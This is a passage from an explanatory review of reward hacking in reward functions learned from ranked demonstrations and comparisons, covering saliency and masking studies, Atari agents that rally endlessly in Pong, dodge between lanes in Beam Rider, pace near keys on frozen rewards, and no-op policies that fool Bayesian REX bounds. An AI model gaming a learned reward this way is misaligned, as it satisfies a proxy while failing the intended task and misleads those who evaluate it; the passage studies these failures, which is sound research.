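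The Space Invaders network gave its highest reward to a screen with every alien destroyed and the protective barriers intact. No demonstration had got that far, so the network extrapolated well here. The map for that screen is bright on the barriers but not on the player's ship. The network may reward intact barriers, which are worth no points, or the map may be bright there because few other objects remain once the aliens are gone. Erasing the barriers from a few frames, or repairing damaged ones, would help to decide between these explanations, but Brown and colleagues report no such test. They conclude from the maps that the networks seem to be learning relevant features.

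### How much a saliency map can establish

That conclusion relies heavily on saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about game-playing agents. Only three of those claims came with any further experimental evidence.

The researchers then tested some typical claims in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games whose internal state an experimenter can edit. In Breakout, a map may light up around a gap in the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for gaps. When they mirrored the wall, the gap did not light up in the same way in its new position. In the maze game Amidar, they measured 1,000 frames and found almost no relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its salience, although nearby enemies had seemed more salient.

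The most relevant test for reward networks concerns Amidar's score display, which was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. The agent's performance fell by different amounts depending on the change, while the saliency of the display stayed nearly the same. The saliency map correctly showed that the display mattered, but not which changes would reduce performance. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot explain an agent's behaviour by themselves.

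These experiments examined policies rather than reward networks, but the warning still applies to the T-REX maps, which come from the same kind of occlusion and have no follow-up tests. A patch of background colour can also create an image that the game would never produce, and the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how it responds to real images. Guesses about a reward network are easier to check than guesses about a policy, because the network outputs a single number for an edited screen and nobody has to play the game. The grid-world study did this kind of check with its hand-made goals.

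Hand-made screens can also show situations that are impossible in play. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, instead compare two short runs that start in the same state and then diverge, and show the average reward of each. In a grid world with a burning building, these pairs helped a second neural network, standing in for a human reader, predict the learned reward of new runs, though not perfectly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models for text, using a language model to remove one suspected feature from a response while changing the rest as little as possible.

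### What masks miss and what they hide

Masking works only if the designer knows which part of the input to hide. Christiano and colleagues and Brown and colleagues chose to hide different parts of Enduro's dashboard, and the odometer remained visible to the T-REX network. Atari games put most of their counters in fixed places, but in a video of a kitchen or a road, a correlate might be a shadow, a background colour or the position of a moving object. If the state is a short list of named quantities, as in the robot tasks from which Tien and colleagues removed distractor features, deleting an input is easy, but the designer still has to know which one to delete.

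No mask can remove survival time, because it isn't a region of the screen. If the entire screen were masked, the T-REX network would output the same number at every step. The sigmoid makes that number positive, so the agent would still earn more by living longer. Christiano and colleagues noticed that when an episode ends depending on what the agent does, the ending carries information about the task, even if the reward is hidden. They concealed the endings from the agent and, in every Atari game except Pong, added a penalty for them to the artificial feedback, so that the network had to learn from comparisons that dying is bad.

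A mask can also hide important information. In Seaquest, the submarine is lost if its oxygen runs out, but with the oxygen meter masked, the T-REX network has to give a full tank and a nearly empty one the same reward if the rest of the screen is identical. The agent beat the best Seaquest demonstration only modestly (747.3 against 600), and it failed completely in Hero, where the masks hid the power level and the inventory. The masks may have contributed to these results, but there is no way to tell without unmasked runs.

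### Masks chosen from gaze, instructions and reasons

Some researchers have tried to get the relevant features from people instead of listing them by hand. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, added a term to the T-REX loss that penalizes the reward network for weak activity where a human player would look. The agents did better than plain T-REX in 15 of 20 Atari games. The average improvement was 390% with 30 minutes of demonstrations, but the standard error was 204 percentage points, so a few games account for much of it. In a Breakout example, the gaze-trained network focused on the ball, as the human did, while the plain network did not. In a Ms. Pac-Man example, people split their gaze between two places and the network failed to cover both.

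Saran and colleagues chose not to use gaze as a hard mask, because players may need to remember things they are not looking at when they make a decision. Their loss therefore does not penalize network activity elsewhere on the screen, which means the method cannot stop a network from using an odometer or a score display.

A language model can choose the mask from an instruction. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, studied a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers, such as the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Given an instruction like "Stay away from the laptop", the language model sets m_j to 1 if input j is relevant and to 0 if it isn't. A hard mask would replace the irrelevant inputs with zeros. The paper instead proposes a soft mask, which adds this penalty to the training loss:

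$$\lambda \sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)})-r(s)\,\bigr|$$

Here s^(j) is the state s with random noise added to input j. Training penalizes the network whenever noise in an input that the language model marked as irrelevant changes the reward. If the language model was wrong, the network can still use that input when this improves its fit to the demonstrations by more than the penalty.

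With perfect masks, both versions did better than a network that only received the instruction as an extra input. With masks from the language model, the hard version did poorly, particularly as the number of demonstrations grew, while the soft version kept most of its advantage. In a separate test of the language model's masks, those for clear instructions kept every relevant input, but 21% of the inputs they kept were irrelevant. For vague instructions such as "Stay away", 47% of the kept inputs were irrelevant, and the masks dropped 9% of the relevant ones. When the language model first clarified the instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, the irrelevant share fell to 30%, but the masks dropped 12% of the relevant inputs.

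On a real robot, soft masks from the language model cut regret by 44.8% compared with the unmasked network. Regret is the gap in true reward between the chosen path and the best available one. The robot experiment is a mild test for reward hacking because the researchers used the learned reward only to choose among recorded paths, not to train a policy that could search for new ways to exploit it. The method also learns from unranked demonstrations, and its 19 labelled numbers are much easier to mask than pixels.

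Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, come closer to the T-REX setting because they learn rewards from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula and run some tests on images. Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector. The method then splits the network's representation of each trajectory into a part along that vector and a part at right angles to it. Training requires the part along the vector to explain the preference. The stricter version also trains the other part to give both trajectories the same reward.

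The test checks directly for a spurious correlate. A robot has to handle the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube always has the same colour within a task. The researchers then swap the colours and measure how often the learned reward is higher for the correct trajectory. The results below are for camera images as input.

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
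| Comparisons, one task at a time | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Comparisons, four tasks together | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Comparisons with reasons, four tasks together | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Before the swap, the single-task rewards were right in 83% to 100% of cases. After it, the reward for pulling was right in only 5%, so it nearly always preferred the wrong cube, as a network that had learned colour would. This is good evidence that rewards learned from comparisons can depend on a visible correlate, which the masked T-REX runs could not show. In the second row, pooling the tasks breaks much of the correlation without any reasons, because the larger cube is red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two.

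ReCouPLe may not need a reason for every comparison. In a version of the picking task that used numerical states instead of images, it scored 78% after the swap with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, compared with 54% for ordinary training on that task alone. But a program generated the reasons, and they always named the true cause. The paper lists as a limitation that people's reasons may be incomplete or wrong.

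In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 350 pairs of runs by a simulated off-road robot. They chose the better run in each pair and ticked tags to give their reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The researchers added the learned reward, at two weights, to a hand-written task reward. They compared the tags with a plain regularizer that penalizes large rewards and sudden changes between steps. At the lower weight, the robot reached its goal in 66.7% of runs with preferences alone, 73.3% with tags and 75.0% with the regularizer. At the higher weight, the figures were 65.0%, 68.3% and 81.7%. The experiment did not include a deliberate spurious correlate, so it doesn't contradict the cube results. It suggests that ordinary regularization, which requires no extra work from annotators,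 may provide some of the benefit of asking for reasons.

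## What happened when agents were trained on learned rewards in Atari

Published training runs in Atari include a few clear cases of reward hacking. For most runs, the papers report only the game score, not the learned reward, so weak learning or luck could explain many of the other results.

Brown and colleagues trained T-REX agents on eight games, once with the demonstrations in their true order and once in the order chosen by the Mechanical Turk workers. Each score below is the average over 30 episodes for the best of three training runs.

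| Game | Best demonstration | Agent, true ranking | Agent, workers' ranking | Workers' labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 | 79.6% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80.4% |
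| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 84.7% |

The researchers also used the rewards learned from the true ranking to judge play that was much better than the demonstrations. In five games, the learned reward kept rising with the true score. The match was weaker in Pong, Hero and Q*bert. Agents trained on these three rewards slightly beat the best demonstration in Pong, scored nothing in Hero and scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration in Q*bert.

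### Endless rallies in Pong

In Pong, a player scores a point when the opponent misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. All 12 demonstrations were losses, the closest by six points. The learned reward was higher for long, undecided games, which Brown and colleagues attribute to overfitting on these demonstrations.

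The learned reward probably came to favour long games because, among losing players, the better ones take longer to lose. But the best winning players finish quickly, so a reward that favours long games would rank every demonstration correctly and still misjudge any agent good enough to win. The T-REX agent's average of −2.0, close to a draw, fits this explanation, but nobody tested it.

Christiano and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an experiment that had no ranked demonstrations. In one variant of their method, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, and some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, repeating the same rally over and over. They say that this happened "sometimes" but give no count. They explain that the agent's behaviour changes as it trains, so a reward fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward.

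Whether endless rallying is hacking depends on the comparison. An agent that never wins or loses a point scores 0, which is better than every T-REX demonstration but a failure compared with the 20 that Ibarz and colleagues list for Christiano's usual method. The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues compares an agent with the policy that supplied the data. It would probably not count either the rallying agent or the T-REX agent as hacking, since the early players were worse. The endless rally is still a clear hack in the ordinary sense, because the agent satisfies the learned reward without playing to win. The T-REX agent's reward had a similar fault, but it had not yet made the agent worse than its demonstrations.

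### Hero, Q*bert and Enduro

The score of zero in Hero is harder to interpret. The demonstrations came from PPO agents trained on the true score, and one of those agents scored 13,235. PPO can therefore learn the game from a suitable reward, which makes the learned reward a more likely cause of the zero than the difficulty of Hero alone. But Brown and colleagues don't report how much learned reward the final agent earned, so it isn't clear whether the agent hacked the reward or failed to learn.

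T-REX had similar trouble when the demonstrations came from novice human players. The agent scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human score was 2,600, and 551 in Ms. Pac-Man, where the best was 1,360. But it beat the best human score in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. Brown and colleagues note that Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man all involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies.

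The T-REX agent's high score in Q*bert looks like luck. In this game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while being chased by enemies, including a snake called Coily. The agent found a repeatable way to score points by making Coily jump off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. The learned reward was a poor guide to play beyond the demonstrations, so the high score is weak evidence that the reward had captured the aim of the game. An agent trained on a reward learned from the workers' less accurate ranking even scored twice as high.

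Agents trained on the true score have found much the same trick. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a list of unintended behaviour in AI systems, describes a Q*bert agent that baited an opponent off a cliff to gain endless extra lives. The loophole is in the game's own scoring, so using it raises the true score and doesn't count as hacking the learned reward. Extra lives might also explain why the T-REX agent learned the trick. Its learned reward was positive at every step, so anything that prolonged the game would have increased the total. Brown and colleagues don't say whether their agent gained lives this way.

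Training on Enduro failed only with the workers' ranking, and Brown and colleagues concluded that the labels were too noisy. Enduro is also hard to learn with a faulty reward, since PPO scored nothing for its first 3,000 training updates even when trained on the true score. The agent that scored 0.03 points may never have started learning, and nothing suggests that it was collecting a high learned reward instead.

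Christiano and colleagues found that people's labels had the opposite effect in the same game. Their contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the true score. The labels helped because they rewarded the steps needed to score a point, and random exploration seldom completes those steps.

### The left-right hack in Beam Rider

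The clearest hack of a reward learned from ranked demonstrations comes from *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. The paper introduced Bayesian REX, which extends T-REX to many possible rewards. In Beam Rider, the player's ship moves sideways along the bottom of the screen and shoots at enemies, which fire down fixed lanes. An agent trained with an early version of Bayesian REX alternated between pressing left and right, which kept the ship between two firing lanes. It survived there for a very long time and hit almost nothing.

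The early version was trained without some of the final version's extra tasks, such as predicting the next state or the time between two frames. These tasks push the network to represent more of what happens on the screen than the ranking alone requires. The researchers then used the final version to evaluate the first 2,000 steps of three agents.

| Agent | True score | Average predicted return |
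|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 2,135.2 | 36.7 |
| Trained on the final learned reward | 649.4 | 68.1 |
| Left-right hack | 2.2 | 28.8 |

The final reward correctly ranks the hack last, but not by much. The hacking agent scored about 0.1% as many points as the agent trained on the true score, but its predicted return was 78% as high. If it kept accumulating predicted return at the same rate, it would pass the other agent's 2,000-step total after about 2,550 steps. The hack's only advantage is long survival, so ending every game at 2,000 steps may make the final reward look safer than it is.

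The second row shows a different error. The final reward predicted almost twice as much return for the agent trained on it as for the agent trained on the true score, although the first agent scored less than a third as many points. The reward therefore ranks these two agents in the wrong order, which is what the two-policy test is meant to detect. Survival time can't explain the error because all three agents played for 2,000 steps, so something about the lower-scoring agent's play must have earned more predicted reward per step.

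That agent still averaged about 5,300 points in full games, four times the best demonstration's score. It scored slowly but survived for roughly 11,000 steps on average. A learned reward can therefore rank two good agents in the wrong order and still train one that far outperforms the demonstrations.

A more suspicious result in the same paper comes from Seaquest, where two agents each scored exactly 0 in all 30 test games, whereas the original T-REX agent had averaged 747. One was trained on an ensemble of five T-REX networks, and the other on a single network that randomly switched off some of its weights. A submarine that fired at random would probably hit something in 30 games, so the agents may have learned to avoid fights. The paper doesn't describe their behaviour, however, and their training may simply have failed.

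### New agents on frozen rewards

Ibarz and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of hacking in Atari because they recorded both the learned reward and the true score during training. They first trained agents in nine games with their usual method, which starts from expert demonstrations and adds comparisons of short clips as the agent plays. A program that knew the true score labelled the clips. The researchers then froze the reward network from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

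The new agent, trained on the finished reward, did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward should make learning easier than one that is still changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the true score collapsed. Failed exploration can't explain this, because the agents were getting better at earning the predicted reward.

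*Goal Misgeneralisation* briefly describes what the three agents did. The Hero agent repeatedly shot at a spider and missed, the Montezuma's Revenge agent kept moving towards a key without picking it up, and the Private Eye agent kept looking left and right.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the reward hacking to learned rewards that arrive at slightly the wrong moment. Each clip lasts 25 steps, and a comparison constrains only the total reward over the clip. If picking up the key is truly worth 1, but the network instead gives 1 for the step just before, any clip that contains both steps still has the right total. But an agent that walks up to the key and backs away 50 times earns 50, while one that takes the key earns 1. Such an error would produce the behaviour in Montezuma's Revenge, and shooting at the spider without hitting it may have a similar cause.

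This kind of error is hard to see in the usual checks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reprints the plots in which Ibarz and colleagues compared learned and true reward over 1,000 steps at a time. It counts Hero among the games where the two agree well, but Hero was one of the three games that collapsed. The plots came from an agent that had already trained successfully and presumably killed its spiders. For the same reason, a high correlation on the demonstrations is weak evidence of what a new agent will find.

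Unlike T-REX's rewards, these were learned from thousands of clip comparisons along with expert demonstrations, and most of the clips showed an agent in the middle of training. The experiment therefore can't show how T-REX's rewards fail, but it shows that a frozen reward can still be hacked even when it was learned from about a hundred times as many comparisons as T-REX used.

Even so, nearly the same games cause trouble in both sets of results. The frozen rewards did not collapse in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest. With the true ranking, T-REX beat its best demonstration in all six of these games but failed in Hero. With human demonstrations, it also failed in Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues had chosen their three problem games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because they are hard to explore. In the last two, points are also so rare that many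 pairs of clips contain none, and the network learns little from those pairs.

### What continuing feedback corrected

Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting hacks when they used the usual method, in which they added comparisons of clips from the agent's latest play and retrained the reward network after every 100,000 steps. If an agent paces in front of a key, the new clips soon show mostly pacing, which ranks below any clip in which the agent scores. The score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong.

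The frozen networks lacked labels for the new agent's behaviour, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also explains the difference this way. The number of labels can't explain it, because the frozen networks had already learned from the whole set, while the original agents spent most of their training with fewer labels.

Continuing feedback didn't always lead to good play. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air. Like Christiano and colleagues, the researchers had replaced the ends of games with a small penalty, and the agent gained more by staying down and shooting enemies than it lost to the penalty. It scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for a similar agent trained on the true reward. The comparisons also didn't show how much more bringing divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies.

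When people supplied the labels, the annotator's mistaken preferences were another reason some learned rewards departed from the game score. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. The network had learned what the annotator preferred, so more labels of the same kind would only have reinforced these rewards.

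*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) shows another limit, in grid worlds and simulated control tasks instead of Atari. It froze a reward model after an initial phase and let the agent continue training on it. This worked where the early data already captured the true reward. In a grid world called Absent Supervisor, the early data did not capture it, and the agent hacked the reward and its performance collapsed. The researchers had to freeze the model because the environment itself gave a bonus for hacking, which the model would have learned if it had kept training, so new feedback helps only if it marks the hack as bad.

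### How often agents hack, and what they exploit

We can't tell from these runs how often agents hack the learned reward. Brown and colleagues report only the best of three runs for each game, which hides most failures. If each run independently had an even chance of failing, all three would fail in one game out of eight on average, which is the failure rate in the table for the true ranking. The same rate would occur if Hero always failed and the other games never did. Picking the best run also requires the true score, which a designer would not have on a real task.

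The frozen-reward curves for Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye show a single run per game. The three collapses in nine games also don't establish a general rate, because the researchers picked those three games for their difficulty. Results can vary a lot within one game, too. In Enduro, an agent trained on the average of the rewards from Bayesian REX scored 488, while one trained on the single most probable reward scored 135.

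The runs also don't show which feature each agent exploited. The Beam Rider reward may have been given for every step the ship stayed alive, for a screen with no shots near the ship, or for the ship's position between two lanes. Any of these would encourage the same left-right movement. Telling them apart would require editing the screens one feature at a time, or collecting demonstrations in which the features no longer occur together and training again. The Atari studies did neither for the hacks they found.

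## Testing learned rewards with policies that should fool them

Scoring a no-op policy, or a recording of deliberately bad play, tests a learned reward without further training. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* reports such tests of Bayesian REX in five Atari games. Bayesian REX produces thousands of rewards that fit the same ranking, so the tests can also show whether disagreement among those rewards indicates that their average is wrong.

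### How Bayesian REX works

Bayesian REX first trains a network to reduce each stack of four frames to 64 numbers, called features. The training combines the T-REX ranking loss with four tasks that need no labels. These tasks use the features to predict which action the player took, predict what comes next, estimate how many steps separate two moments of a game, and redraw the frames.

The researchers then freeze the features φ(s) and make the reward a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s). Learning a reward now means choosing 64 weights. The total reward of a game is w · Φ, where Φ is the sum of the features over the whole game, so each demonstration has to pass through the network only once. The probability of the ranking under a given set of weights is the Bradley-Terry formula, multiplied over all pairs:

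$$P(\text{ranking} \mid w) = \prod_{A \prec B} \frac{e^{\,w \cdot \Phi_B}}{e^{\,w \cdot \Phi_A} + e^{\,w \cdot \Phi_B}}$$

T-REX looks for one reward that makes this probability high. Bayesian REX instead samples from the posterior over rewards with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible weights. At each step, the algorithm adds a little noise to the current weight vector w and rescales it to length 1. If the new weights make the ranking more probable, the walk moves to them. If they make it half as probable, the walk moves with probability one half and otherwise stays where it is. In the long run, the walk visits each region of weights in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

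The walk takes 200,000 steps. The researchers discard the first 5,000 and keep every 20th after that, which leaves about 9,750 sets of weights. A laptop can generate 100,000 steps in about five minutes. Older Bayesian methods must solve a reinforcement learning problem for every reward they consider, which takes more than ten hours each time in Atari.

The sampling may favour rewards for survival. The formula compares whole games, so differences in length no longer cancel as they do with T-REX's snippets of equal length. The researchers also exclude any weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return, so a step in that game earns at least zero on average under every sampled reward.

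To evaluate a policy, the researchers play 100 games with it, sum the features over each game, and average the sums. Each sampled reward is a set of weights, and multiplying the averages by the weights and adding the results gives one predicted return. Suppose there are only two features and a policy's averages are 30 and 200. The weights (0.8, 0.6) give a predicted return of 144, while (0.96, −0.28) give −27.2. The mean over all the samples is the policy's predicted return, and the value that 95% of the samples' predictions exceed is its 5th-percentile bound. The researchers hope that a policy that hacks the reward will have a low bound even if its mean is high, because some of the sampled rewards will give it a low return. The predictions are not in game points, so they are useful only for comparing policies.

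The paper's tables are inconsistent about which agents were trained on the mean of the sampled rewards and which on the most probable one, the MAP reward. The main table lists the Enduro score of 487.7 under the mean reward, but two appendix tables list it under the MAP reward. Scores from separate test games support the main table for Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but are too close or too noisy to settle Beam Rider and Breakout. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) has the same inconsistency. It is safer to identify these agents by their scores than by their labels.

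### Doing nothing in five games

The researchers first evaluated four saved copies of an agent, A to D, from successive stages of training on the true score. The predicted returns ranked them correctly, except for a near tie between C and D in Seaquest. But the better copies also tended to play longer games, so a reward for survival alone could have produced much the same order. To check this, the researchers added a no-op policy, which scored 0 in every game. The table compares it with D, the best of the four copies.

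| Game | Length of no-op game | Mean, D | Mean, no-op | Bound, D | Bound, no-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 57.6 | 102.5 | 31.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 7,000 | 13.9 | 41.2 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 526.2 | 245.9 | 192.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 99,994 | 55.8 | 2,471.6 | 25.3 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 150.5 | 18.8 | 63.8 | 3.8 |

The mean was wrong in exactly the games where doing nothing keeps the player alive. In Space Invaders, the aliens soon shoot an idle player, and in Enduro, an idle driver loses the race after about as many steps as a poor one. The no-op policy came last in both. In Beam Rider and Seaquest, it survived until the emulator stopped the game at 99,994 steps, and in Breakout, the player can't lose a life until they release the ball. The no-op policy's mean was higher than D's in these three games.

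In Beam Rider, the bound fell to −1,557, which exposed the hack. In Seaquest it failed completely, because the no-op policy's bound was 33 times as high as D's. Nearly all of the sampled rewards overrated idling, and a measure of disagreement can't detect such a widely shared mistake.

In Breakout, the no-op policy, which never released the ball, had a bound of 1.0, lower than those of B, C and D but higher than A's 0.5. More worryingly, an agent trained with Bayesian REX scored 401 points, about ten times as many as D, and had the highest mean, 98.2, but its bound was −370.2. Choosing between policies by their bounds would therefore have favored the no-op policy over this agent.

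The researchers attribute this to the best demonstration scoring only 32, which means no demonstration reached the top layers of bricks. The ranking can't rule out that only the lower bricks should be hit. An idle screen, by contrast, probably looks much like the opening of every demonstration. The bound therefore penalized unfamiliar play more than bad play, which is a serious drawback for a method meant to produce agents that outperform their demonstrations.

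An earlier version of the method gave the opposite result on the same game. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, took their features from networks trained only on the ranking and required the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. The Breakout no-op policy, which they ran for all 99,994 steps, had a mean of 6,256.2 and a bound of −134.9, the lowest bound of any policy they tested in that game. Two agents that scored 393 and 420 had bounds of 25.2 and 75.7, higher than those of any saved copy. Here the bound worked as intended, although the demonstrations were the same. The result evidently depends on how the features and weights are set up, and a designer without the true score would have no obvious way to choose between the two versions.

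### Dividing by the length of the game

Much of the no-op policy's success comes from collecting reward over many steps. The next table gives each figure per 1,000 steps, based on the average length of the policy's games.

| Game | Mean per 1,000 steps, D | Mean per 1,000 steps, no-op | Bound per 1,000 steps, D | Bound per 1,000 steps, no-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 19.4 | 1.0 | 10.6 | −15.6 |
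| Breakout | 13.6 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Enduro | 135.3 | 74.0 | 49.6 | −9.5 |
| Seaquest | 24.6 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 8.4 |
| Space Invaders | 177.4 | 37.3 | 75.2 | 7.5 |

In Beam Rider, the sampled rewards on average give an idle step about a nineteenth of what they give a step of D's play. The idle game still earns more in total because it lasts 34 times as long as D's game of 2,965 steps. In Seaquest, an idle step earns as much as a step of D's play, so the reward would be wrong even if both games had the same length.

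A longer game increases both the mean and the spread of the predictions. Each sampled reward applies the same weights to every step, so its error on an idle screen repeats thousands of times without averaging out. If two rewards differ by 0.01 on an idle step, they differ by about 1,000 over 99,994 steps. In Beam Rider, the gap between the mean and the bound is 64 times as wide for the no-op policy as for D. Per step it is only 1.9 times as wide, and the rest of the difference comes from the length of the game.

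A longer idle game therefore moves the bound further from zero but can't change its sign. If at least 5% of the sampled rewards give a negative reward for idling, as in Beam Rider, a long enough game produces a very negative bound. If fewer than 5% do, as in Seaquest, a long enough game produces a better bound than any real player's. Breakout was also below 5%, but its no-op game lasted only 7,000 steps. At the same rate, the bound would have reached about 14 after 99,994 steps, more than twice D's.

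Comparing the bound per step would have ranked the no-op policy below all four saved copies in every game, though only narrowly in Seaquest. It would not have corrected the result for the Breakout agent that scored 401, whose bound is still −42.2 per 1,000 steps. Dividing by length also ignores that staying alive is often part of playing well, so a player who scores a few quick points and dies would look better than one who scores steadily for an hour.

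To test whether D-REX had learned more than to reward survival, Brown trained control agents on Atari games with a reward of +1 for every step and nothing else. In Beam Rider, the control agent scored 5,583.5, while the best demonstration in that experiment scored 2,216. The control agent also beat the best demonstration in Breakout and Q*bert, but scored 1 in Seaquest and 0 in Enduro. D-REX did better than the control in every game except Pong, so its rewards contained some information beyond survival. However, the Beam Rider agents trained with Bayesian REX averaged about 5,500 and 5,900, roughly the same as the control agent.

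Brown attributes the failures in Seaquest and Enduro to players being able to extend those games indefinitely by doing nothing. The no-op tests support this for Seaquest but not for Enduro, where the idle game ended after 3,322 steps. The Enduro agent more likely failed because a constant reward does not reflect progress until the player has overtaken enough cars to prolong the game.

### Acting out good and bad play

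A no-op policy is easy to write but is a crude imitation of bad play, so one of the researchers played three of the games by hand, sometimes well and sometimes badly on purpose. Bayesian REX then evaluated each recording.

In Beam Rider, the learned reward ranked four 1,000-step recordings correctly by both mean and bound. The good player (1,092 points) had a mean of 12.4, and a clumsy one (396 points) had 10.7. A player who moved and fired constantly but tried to miss had 8.4, and one who steered into enemy fire had 6.6. This is fairly good evidence that the reward depends on hitting enemies, because the player who tried to miss had a lower mean than the clumsy one despite constantly moving and firing.

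Space Invaders was harder. The table shows the predictions for the full games and for the first 600 steps of each. The scores are for full games.

| Behaviour | Score | Length | Mean, full game | Mean, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 47.8 |
| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Fires rapidly without dodging | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 40.9 |
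| Shoots its own shelters | 80 | 712 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| Hides behind a shelter | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 32.4 |
| Fires but misses on purpose | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 30.0 |
| Dodges without firing | 0 | 722 | 45.1 | 31.3 |

Over full games, hiding ranked second, ahead of two players who had scored hundreds of points by shooting aliens. The bound was also wrongly higher for hiding (39.0) than for the player who shot two columns (25.9). An eighth recording, of a player who sought out enemy fire, lasted only 266 steps and correctly ranked last.

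After the researchers cut the recordings to 600 steps, the three highest scorers also had the three highest predicted rewards, but the margins were small. The hider earned 94% as much predicted reward as the player who shot two columns, and deliberate missing earned 63% as much as good play. Most of the predicted reward seems to be for things all seven players had in common, such as being alive.

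Dividing by length would not have fixed the order, because the hider also had the second-highest reward per step over the full game. Its predicted reward was 32.4 for the first 600 steps and 50.6 for the remaining 338, so its reward per step nearly tripled although it never hit anything. The good player's reward per step tripled too. Something that changes during the game, perhaps the position of the aliens, appears to raise the reward regardless of who is playing. T-REX's rule for pairing snippets, which Bayesian REX also uses to train its features, could contribute to this.

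In Enduro, all four recordings lasted 3,325 steps, and Bayesian REX again ranked them correctly. The good driver had a mean of 246.7, ahead of one who kept overtaking cars and then letting them pass (230.0), one who stayed beside the last car (190.8) and one who rammed other cars (148.4). But the idle car in the no-op test had almost the same mean as the good driver, 245.9, even though it scored 0 over nearly as many steps and the good driver scored 177. The idle car's bound was also much higher, at −31.7 against −113.2. If both tests used the same sampled rewards, which the paper doesn't state, Bayesian REX could rank human drivers against each other but not against a program. All the demonstrations came from trained agents, so the human driving may have differed too much from the training data.

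### Repairing the reward with one or two more rankings

The researchers also tried adding the misjudged behaviour to the ranking. In Breakout, they ranked one game from the agent that scored 401 above the 12 demonstrations and one no-op game below them, which added 25 comparisons to the original 66. They then reran the random walk. The lecture slides *GANs, Adversarial IRL, and Bayesian Reward Learning* note that the pre-trained features stayed the same. In Seaquest, they added only 3,000 steps of no-op play, ranked last.

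| Game and policy | Mean before | Mean after | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, agent that scored 401 | 98.2 | 606.8 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Breakout, D | 13.9 | 26.3 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Breakout, no-op | 41.2 | −5.0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Seaquest, D | 55.8 | 3.2 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| Seaquest, no-op | 2,471.6 | −321.7 | 842.5 | −578.2 |

Both repairs worked on the policies they were meant to correct. They also took little effort, since a person can see at a glance that a policy that leaves the submarine still is not playing the game, and sampling again takes minutes. The result fits the bricks-and-steps example, in which one idle run ruled out most of the remaining rewards.

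The Seaquest repair shrank the predictions for ordinary play by more than 90% and left D's prediction slightly below B's, although D scored 888 and B scored 827. The reward has only 64 weights, and the weight vector has a fixed length, so shifting a lot of weight to the features that separate idling from playing leaves less for those that separate good play from fair play. The differences are small and the paper doesn't discuss them, but adding one extreme example may make a reward less sensitive to finer distinctions.

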